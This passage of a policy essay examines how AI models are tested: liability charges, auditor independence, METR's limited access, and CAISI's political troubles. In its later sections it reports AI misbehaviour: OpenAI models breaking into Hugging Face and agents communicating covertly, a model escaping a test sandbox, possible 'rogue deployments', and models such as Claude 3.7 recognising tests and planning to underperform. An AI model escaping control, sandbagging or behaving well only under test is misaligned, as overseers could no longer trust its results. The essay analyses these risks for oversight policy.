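With a public tester, the same idea works with a much smaller charge. If officials find half of all faults before release, an extra charge of just over $30 million is enough, as the table of *P* shows. Many developers could pay that, and officials could impose it before anyone is hurt. They also don't have to establish whether the company failed to look or looked and kept quiet, because it pays in either case. The charge would sometimes fall on a company that had tested carefully and missed the fault. That is unfair, but it still gives the company a reason to test better.

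Courts could instead hold a company's failure to test against it, for example by presuming that the missing test would have revealed the danger unless the company shows otherwise. That would help victims with one of the hardest parts of a negligence claim. It wouldn't help victims who don't know that a model was involved, or which one.

*The Conscience Fallacy* proposes a presumption that if someone reports a harm, a developer that keeps its model closed must show that its model wasn't to blame. A developer with good logs could sometimes do this, so the rule would encourage developers to keep them. But the presumption depends on whether a model is closed, not whether anyone tested it. It would burden a developer that had thoroughly tested a closed model and spare one that had published an untested model for anyone to download. Some developers might escape it by releasing their models' files.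 A presumption against untested models, open or closed, would avoid these problems.

Regulators could also charge developers a fee before release. Singh and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer can expect to earn back its market-entry fee only if its model meets the rules, so a developer that expects to fail stays out. The scheme assumes that developers know how their models will perform, but one that doesn't know has a good reason to find out before it pays.

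### Lighter penalties for companies that look

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried reducing the penalties for violations that companies find and report themselves. Under its Audit Policy of 1995, a company that finds a violation through regular self-checks, reports it promptly and corrects it within 60 days doesn't pay the punitive part of the fine, but still pays back whatever it gained by breaking the law. If it found the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75% of the punitive part. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

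The EPA presented the policy as a success because about 670 organisations had used it by October 1999. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies had reported in 137 cases under the policy with those the EPA had found by ordinary means between 1994 and 1999.

| | Reported under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
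| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court |

Companies rarely reported releasing pollution. The telephone company GTE, for example, reported that it had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

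The way the EPA calculates fines may explain much of this. A company that reports its own violation pays only the part of the fine that the EPA won't waive, while one that keeps quiet pays the whole fine if the EPA catches it. A company therefore gains by reporting if its chance of getting caught is greater than the share of the fine it would still have to pay. That share was about 2% for GTE, which had saved little by not doing the paperwork. If a factory had saved a lot by not installing a filter, the share might be half, and the factory would report itself only if it thought the EPA was more likely than not to find out.

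Pfaff and Sanchirico consider other explanations too. Some companies may have confessed to small violations to distract officials from large ones, or may have feared that neighbours would sue over emissions. Others may have found serious leaks and fixed them without telling anyone. These successes would not appear in the figures, and the policy doesn't reward them.

Some American states tried broader protection, such as keeping the documents from a company's self-checks confidential or waiving penalties for violations that a company reported. The economists Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Confidentiality and limited waivers tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping waivers increased it because companies had less reason to prevent violations. *Turning Themselves In* found no evidence that confidentiality led companies to report more violations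 to the EPA. Both results can be true if companies used the protection to find and fix problems without reporting them.

For AI, this suggests a narrow safe harbour. If a developer found, reported and fixed a fault before the public tester found it, officials could waive the extra charge *P* but still hold the developer liable for any harm the fault went on to cause. The EPA's experience suggests that developers would mostly report faults they expected officials to find anyway, so the offer would be more useful alongside a public tester that was good at finding faults.

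## What happens when the tester depends on the company it tests?

Governments can leave outside testing to private evaluators, which already do much of it. But a developer usually chooses its evaluator, may offer to pay it, and can choose not to invite it back. Economists have measured how much this kind of dependence matters, though they studied polluting factories, not AI companies.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

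The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, which took measurements and sent a report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants over two years, randomly assigning 233 to the new arrangement while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

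Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical gap between a plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports.

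Some firms audited plants under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the false reports. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the random assignment, the common fund or the repeat measurements mattered most. It also provides little evidence about access, because the law already required the plants to let auditors in.

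### A melon farm and an airliner

Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, hired a private firm to audit its packing shed, and the firm passed the job to a subcontractor. In late July 2011, the subcontractor scored the shed 96% and rated it "superior". About a week later, people who had eaten the farm's melons began falling ill with *Listeria*. The outbreak sickened 147 people and killed at least 33.

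The audit hadn't included any tests for bacteria. FDA inspectors took 39 samples from the farm's equipment and surroundings, and 13 contained *Listeria* that matched the patients'. The auditor had noted that the farm didn't disinfect its wash water, but the scoring system barely penalised this. The audit therefore gave false assurance, which is confidence that a passed test doesn't justify. Peanut Corporation of America had also received a "superior" rating the year before officials traced an outbreak to it.

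The Boeing 737 MAX shows a closer kind of dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets approved Boeing employees check parts of a design on its behalf. While the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing changed a new flight-control system so that it could move the plane's tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change. After false readings from a single sensor on each plane, the system pushed down the noses of two planes, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people.

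The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) says that 39% of the Boeing employees who answered a 2016 survey about their work checking aircraft for the FAA perceived possible undue pressure. The FAA also misunderstood what it was certifying. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if the developer keeps training the model after the test.

### What private AI evaluators get to see

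The team that became METR depended on OpenAI for access when it tested GPT-4 in early 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version of the model, including further training by the testers. The team also described its arrangements with developers as informal, with no firm commitments on access.

Evaluators now see more of the models they test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Those testing for hacking and biological dangers could use versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in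 AI models, and Irregular, which tests their hacking ability, have published reports on OpenAI's models.

METR got further in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't yet make one very hard to stop. No law required the companies to take part, and the findings were unflattering, so a private evaluator can sometimes learn things that a developer might prefer to leave unexamined.

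METR depends less on the companies it tests for money than Gujarat's auditors did. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in cash or in free use of its models. It never makes payment depend on the results, though a tester may still hope for another contract. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from the staff of leading developers. It is funded mainly by other donations. UK AISI is one of its funders, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice. But METR uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it must also compete with them for staff.

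But METR needs access to do this work, and the companies can withdraw it whenever they like. An AI developer can choose to have no outside tester, whereas the Gujarat plants could only choose which auditor to use.

### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their reports before the testers publish them. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published defines its confidential information to include whatever testers discover by using an unreleased model. Another excerpt relaxes the restriction for research on publicly available versions. The rules are therefore strictest for models that OpenAI uses only internally or holds back because they are too dangerous to release.

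For example, METR made a small cut to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) at OpenAI's request. METR had examined how OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and had recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's danger thresholds. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and says its conclusions stayed the same, but the review lost evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism.

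The companies in the 2026 risk report had no right to approve it, but they could remove any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these cuts only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. Any company could also leave the project partway through without METR telling anyone. The theory of unravelling suggests that silence hurts a company only if other people notice it. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth left after seeing its results.

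METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It rarely contested cuts, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons would be useful to customers and would give the worst performer a commercial reason to improve. UK AISI, by contrast, has published them.

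Confidentiality rules also limit what an evaluator's staff can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Developers would share little without such rules, but the rules make it hard for staff who see something alarming to warn anyone outside.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation, received company data, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

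In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the limits on this investigation. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data from only one week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had communicated with each other for weeks.

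Blumenthal has his own bill to require independent audits, and in his letter he asks OpenAI whether it withheld information but does not establish that it did. But if the newspaper's account is right, investigators could easily have missed activity that lasted much longer than a week. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks future investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

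On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR.

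OpenAI, however, says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

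The three deny wrongdoing. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. The group's joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge the dismissals. Korbak's account of what he was told and OpenAI's account of a policy violation could both be true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still pass on something he shouldn't. Either way, the dismissals may make outside testing harder. Evaluators rely on a company's staff to explain what they are looking at, and staff who believe a colleague lost his job over his dealings with METR will probably tell METR less. The three dismissed employees also fear that OpenAI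 will use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but want a supervisor to oversee them. They found that most outside assessments in January 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products. They want auditors to see much more, including a model's internal workings, the company's records of safety decisions, and how its own staff use AI.

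Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much they can conclude from an audit. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The second requires more non-public information and covers risks across the company. At the third, auditors would take even less on trust, and at the fourth they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but neither level is technically possible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and want the leading companies to reach the second soon.

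Such labels would help with the Jensen Farms problem, since a buyer who saw a first-level audit would know that the auditor had accepted much of what the company said without checking it. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when a model or its safeguards change, which deals with the problem the FAA had.

One proposal is to model the supervision of AI auditors on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A similar non-profit body for AI would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

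Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Every source of funding still puts some pressure on auditors.

| Who pays | Example | What could still influence the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The company under test | Jensen Farms, OpenAI's paid testers | Hope of another contract |
| A common fund | The Gujarat experiment | Little, if someone else assigns the evaluator |
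| Donors | METR | Need for access and free use of models |
| A government | METR's contract with the EU's AI Office | The government's own priorities |

A common fund looks like the best way to pay evaluators, but Gujarat combined its fund with random assignment of auditors. If developers paid into a fund and still chose their own evaluators, an evaluator that wanted more work would still have to please them. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September lets companies hire their own evaluators, much as Gujarat's old system did.

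### Paying an auditor to be thorough

Even an auditor with no reason to please the company may do as little work as it can. In *Both Eyes Open* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han study a market in which AI companies must buy audits from private firms and the government rewards those firms. The paper shows that paying auditors a bounty for every violation they catch can make them less thorough, because companies learn how thorough each auditor is and adjust to it.

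Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough audit costs the auditor 2 more than a careless one, and that an auditor earns a bounty of 10 for finding a violation. A company behaves safely if its auditor is thorough and cuts corners if its auditor is careless. Neither auditor earns the bounty, because the thorough one has no violations to find and the careless one misses them. The thorough auditor has still spent 2 more, so thorough auditors go out of business.

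Bova and his co-authors recommend paying auditors unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. Let *s* be the chance that the government discovers a miss.

| | Thorough auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 10 for each violation found | −2 | 0 |
| 10 for every audit, unless the government discovers a miss | 8 | 10(1 − *s*) |

Thoroughness now pays if *s* is above 20%. If the fee were 40 instead of 10, it would pay whenever *s* was above 5%, but no fee makes thoroughness pay if *s* is zero. Somebody has to recheck the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or trace harms back to models that passed. Rechecking is difficult for an unreleased AI model because a second tester also needs the developer's permission.

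Heavier penalties for developers may not solve this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between an AI program that answers questions and an auditor program that decides whether to check the answers. In the game's only equilibrium, doubling the gap between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one halves how often the auditor checks. The share of good answers stays the same, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. The equilibrium isn't stable, and the players are programs in training, so this is only a loose guide to how companies behave. But it suggests that large fines for developers can't replace giving auditors a good reason to check.

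### Would a government tester be more independent?

Brundage and colleagues' doubts about governments' expertise and speed are only partly justified. Expertise is scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, where the pay is far better than in universities. But METR also has trouble matching developers' salaries, and UK AISI has hired people good enough to break safeguards built by OpenAI and Anthropic.

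Government bodies can also test models quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published their first assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. But changing a law takes much longer, so private auditors with flexible standards may adapt better than officials who must follow a test written into law.

A stronger reason to keep private evaluators is that a single government tester concentrates power. Its blind spots would affect every model, and a government that sees each new model first might want to use the model's hacking ability as well as measure it. With several evaluators, one can catch what another misses. But developers that can choose their evaluator will be tempted to pick the one least likely to cause trouble. Hatheway points out that developers often deny full access to evaluators they have no relationship with.

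Private evaluators need the developer's goodwill to get access, as UK AISI and CAISI do. A legislature could end that dependence by requiring developers to give access. Officials could then assign private evaluators, as the EU's AI Office already can, instead of doing all the testing themselves.

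## What new problems come with a government tester?

A government tester depends on the support of politicians rather than on contracts from the companies it tests. Politicians have their own interests in AI, because governments buy the models, promote the companies and want hacking tools for their security agencies. The American centre, CAISI, had a bad year in 2026 and illustrates most of the problems with government testing.

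### Hired and dismissed within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, then called CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. But according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department said it chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Neither account suggests that he lacked the skills for the job.

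His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman was filling in while also running its parent agency, NIST, which he had led only since 30 June.

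The technical staff can run tests without a permanent director. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, after Fall had left. But an acting head is in a weak position to argue with the White House. Burns' removal may also discourage other good candidates, since many people who know how to test the most capable models have worked for a company that makes them.

### What the centre stopped publishing

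On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which created the NSA's classified hacking test. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that report and adds that the centre was expected to keep evaluating models internally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

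That is an overstatement. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported order, and published a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST also lists later work, including the GLM-5.3 assessment and a guide to handling incidents during training and testing.

The centre seems to have stopped publishing results about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had asked it to publish them "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the centre's latest assessments left these results out (Khanna, 2026).

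Public tests of American models are harder to find, and the June order may not be the reason. NIST's list includes a joint American and British test of a model before its release, from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, but no similar report since it became CAISI in June 2025. If the list is complete, the centre had told the public little about American models for a year before anyone told it to stop. Transformer also found no weaknesses discovered by CAISI in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, though they describe several that UK AISI discovered.

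So an American company choosing a model can read a government report on the faults of Chinese models but not American ones. This suits a government that wants American AI to sell, but it could also have an innocent explanation. The centre can download Chinese open-weight models freely, while it tests unreleased American models under agreements that may require confidentiality.

There is a case for withholding some findings, since a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help an attacker choose one. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants the reports to resume, asks for publication only "to the extent possible" in the letter accompanying *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). But UK AISI publishes scores for named American models while leaving out details that would help attackers, and the American centre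 could do the same.

### A test with secret rules

The White House has also withheld the framework explaining how its voluntary test works. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework, the terms on which companies take part, and the rules about who gets access to new models, TechRadar reports. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But about a month later the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

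Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model on them. It's much harder to see why the terms of participation should be secret. The Next Web points out that companies can't publicly challenge a threshold that nobody outside the process can see. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has a history of playing companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. Protect Democracy is suing the government and will naturally choose the worst interpretation, but public rules would let a company show that officials had treated it differently from a competitor.

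### Moving closer to the president

Critics fear that the White House will tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Gizmodo names Cairncross among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office.

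A White House official told The Information that the move was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

They have a point, because the centre hasn't gained much influence by being further away. In June the government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline. CAISI appears to have tested them days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes part of that struggle, in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and the Treasury Secretary's allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

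UK AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. This closeness hasn't stopped it from publishing unflattering results about models from companies the government wants to attract.

A politician's ability to stop a report probably matters more. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence. The law would have to protect the centre's right to publish as well as its existence, since an order like the one reported in June would work just as well against a permanent agency.

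### Can a government prefer not to know?

A government may have its own reasons to avoid bad news about AI. If its testers found that a leading American model could help people make weapons, the government would have to either restrict a company it wants to succeed or explain later why it hadn't.

So far, the American government has shown more secrecy than ignorance. The centre kept testing after the reported order. The NSA's test is meant to identify which models are good at hacking, and the government acted within hours when someone warned it about Anthropic's safeguards. Officials clearly want to know about hacking because it threatens their own systems.

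Officials may be less curious about dangers other than hacking. An order that covers only hacking and a budget too small for much else both reduce the chance that officials will learn something they would have to act on. The CDC did something similar when it stopped requiring FoodNet's sites to track *Listeria*, which made it harder to see whether infections were rising. But saving money could also explain these decisions, and no public evidence shows that officials feared what they would find.

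Outsiders have the same trouble interpreting silence from a government as from a developer. Khanna asked the Commerce Department whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, because he couldn't tell from CAISI's reports. CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the results, or it may have stopped running them.

### When the state is also the customer

After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Yet according to Mitchell, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a federal court in California found one version of the label to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's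 speech, while an appeals court upheld another version, issued under a different law.

That dispute concerned the Pentagon's use of the models, not a test, but it made the government's next decision about Anthropic hard to interpret. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The government quickly imposed export controls. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

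Many security experts who had seen the research thought the government had overreacted, because other models could do some of the same things. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that people were asking whether the action was about Anthropic or about all the most capable American models. Officials had released too little about Amazon's findings for outsiders to check. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which suggests it wasn't simply punishing Anthropic. A published assessment from a tester with no stake in the dispute would have been much better evidence.

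Promoting an industry can also conflict with testing it. The U.S. Department of Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth, described CAISI as "pro-innovation" when it remade the centre in 2025. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War (the Pentagon), according to Transformer. None of these would be neutral. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Pentagon has just spent months fighting a developer over how it may use that developer's model. In May the administration was considering having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

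A buyer can still be a good tester of a product. Costco had a strong reason to test its suppliers' beef honestly, because its own customers would suffer if it didn't. A government that uses AI to process benefit claims likewise wants to know if the model makes mistakes. The conflict of interest is more serious when the government wants to use the same ability that makes a model dangerous.

Hacking is the clearest example. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it could have a use for any model that does alarmingly well on its hacking test. It might favour a longer delay before the public release to keep its advantage, or stay quiet about a flaw it wanted to exploit. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but the test is classified, so there might be none even if it had.

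The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and proposes using outside assessors. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and officials would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the federation thinks the extra time would be manageable. But they work under contracts with the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, so they are less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

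The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. Searching its own software for flaws weeks before its competitors can gives a company a valuable advantage, and outsiders currently can't tell why officials accepted one company and not another.

### Ten million dollars a year

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

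PulseNet costs about as much as CAISSI, but its laboratories could use the same gel method for two decades, whereas tests of AI models become obsolete far sooner. Axios reports that many leading models now score so high on routine hacking tests that their scores hardly distinguish them.

Harder tests are expensive to build. Someone asked EquiStamp, a private evaluator, to make a tougher version of a popular hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. ExploitBench, the test that UK AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3, contains 41 flaws. Buying 41 unpublished ones would cost about $2 million to $4 million, or 20% to 40% of CAISI's yearly budget. The NSA probably has less trouble getting such flaws because it looks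 for them itself, which is a good practical reason to let it run the hacking test despite its conflict of interest.

Running the tests also takes a lot of computing. UK AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, their simulated network attack. Ten attempts by one model at this one simulation could therefore use a billion tokens.

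Speed is another problem, because a public tester often has to choose between testing a model thoroughly and reporting on it while it is still new. Twenty-two days after GLM-5.2's release, CAISI finished assessing it, and it published the results nine days later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 within four weeks of that publication. The first report on Kimi K3 was much quicker but much less thorough.

Developers make this worse when they give testers only a few days. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says deadlines are short and access is limited because companies cooperate voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". METR and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, which would also give them more time.

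Earlier testing needs secure facilities, because a tester can cause the harm it is looking for, as OpenAI did in the break-in at Hugging Face. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped from an outside evaluator's test environment in August and reached the open internet. A poorly funded government tester might be as careless.

Funding should be the easiest of these problems to fix. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the centre, which is more than UK AISI appears to get. But when some lawmakers tried to add more money to a separate bill in June, a House spending rule limited them to $20 million, according to Transformer. More money also wouldn't make developers or other agencies act on the centre's results, since neither has to.

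### What a pass is worth

When the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the company announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Amazon's researchers had just got past the old safeguards, and UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined up to the end of 2025, though Anthropic's may still have been strong compared with other companies'. A customer who reads such praise in a company's announcement can't see which attacks the testers tried or how long they had.

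A government test can create false assurance even if the testers do good work, and the danger is greater when the test is narrower. The NSA tests only for hacking, but a developer could truthfully advertise that its model had been through a federal safety test, and few customers would ask which one.

A narrow test can mislead in either direction. The network in The Last Ones is undefended, for example, which may make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. Public testers can reduce the problem by describing the limits of their tests, as CAISI did in its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Readers don't get these caveats when the government doesn't publish the results, as with the NSA's test.

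### Models that recognise a test

A product can also behave differently when someone is testing it. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the engine to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an AI model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. A model could do this without being conscious, as the cars did.

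In one early reported example, the instructions for a biology test implied to Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to get some answers wrong on purpose, then noted that this looked like a test of ethics. It gave the right answers, but partly because it had recognised a test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

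Newer models show more signs of knowing when they are being tested. Chan told Axios in July 2026 that models were cheating more and learning to recognize when someone was evaluating them. OpenAI's November safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also found more signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much this matters. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new coding model is untrustworthy, in which case it would put a security hole in 1% of the programs it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no holes. The chance that an untrustworthy model would pass by luck is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company can be almost certain that the model is sound.

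If an untrustworthy model can always recognise a test, it will pass every time and the company learns nothing. Most real cases probably fall between always and never recognising a test. The table extends the example to a model that has some chance of recognising the whole series as a test and, if it does, behaves well throughout.

| Chance that an untrustworthy model recognises the tests | Chance that a model that passes is untrustworthy |
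|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a 10% chance that a model detects it is being tested leaves a risk about 2,000 times as large as before. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce that risk, because nearly all of it comes from models that detect the testing.

The 50% starting point is arbitrary, and a lower one makes the result less alarming. If the company began with a 1% suspicion and the chance of recognition is 10%, a pass would reduce that suspicion to about 0.1%. The test is still useful, but a pass lowers the suspicion by a factor of about ten rather than thousands.

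Private evaluators face the same difficulty, though a government's mistaken approval probably reassures more people. The best response is to supplement tests by reading a model's reasoning and examining how it behaved when the developer's own staff used it, as METR has done with some companies' permission. A government wouldn't need permission if it had the legal power to demand these records.

### Would testing delay useful models?

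Testers with the power to hold back releases may hold back good products too. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this argument in response to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser. Hassett had said the administration was considering letting developers release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug".

The article's main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites expert estimates that delays in approving these drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Its explanation is the FDA's incentives, since officials get into trouble when an approved drug harms someone, while few people notice the patients who die waiting.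 A second problem, according to the article, is that start-ups would struggle to afford an approval process that large companies could easily pay for.

The concern about incentives is a good one, and it would apply to any AI regulator that could block a release. But the comparison with drugs exaggerates the likely delay. The article says drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. The drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials, so most of it isn't time spent waiting for officials. The NSA's test gives the government up to 30 days, which is 7% to 10% of a model's life by the article's figures.

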